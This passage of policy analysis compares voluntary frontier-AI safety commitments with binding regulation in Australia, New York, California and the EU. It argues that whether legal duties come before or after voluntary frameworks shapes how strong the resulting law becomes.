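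Critics argue that companies offer voluntary measures to avoid law. Australia partly fits this, since it had voluntary standards and no binding rules for frontier developers when the agent got in. But White & Case reports that the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had recommended against mandatory guardrails because it preferred existing laws and feared chilling innovation. Neither reason depends on voluntary standards working, so the government might have waited even without them.

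The evidence that voluntary practice weakens law is stronger in New York. The legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and Governor Hochul replaced it with a text modelled on what companies already did. Industry pressure was a major reason, but the California model also gave her a respectable alternative to sign. Supporters of the replacement can argue that a stricter bill might have failed, as SB 1047 did in California. That is plausible, and it suggests that existing practice makes a modest law easier to pass and a demanding one harder.

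The EU Code is the best evidence that it matters whether legal duties come before or after voluntary commitments. Its drafters drew on the same company frameworks but kept outside evaluation and the duty to stop, because companies that rejected the Code would remain under the AI Act. Developers in California would have had no such legal duties if SB 53 had failed. Australia has to choose between these models. Its law will resemble California's if the regulator can only check that companies follow their own frameworks. The power to reject weak frameworks, as the eSafety Commissioner rejected weak codes, would give developers a reason to write stronger ones.
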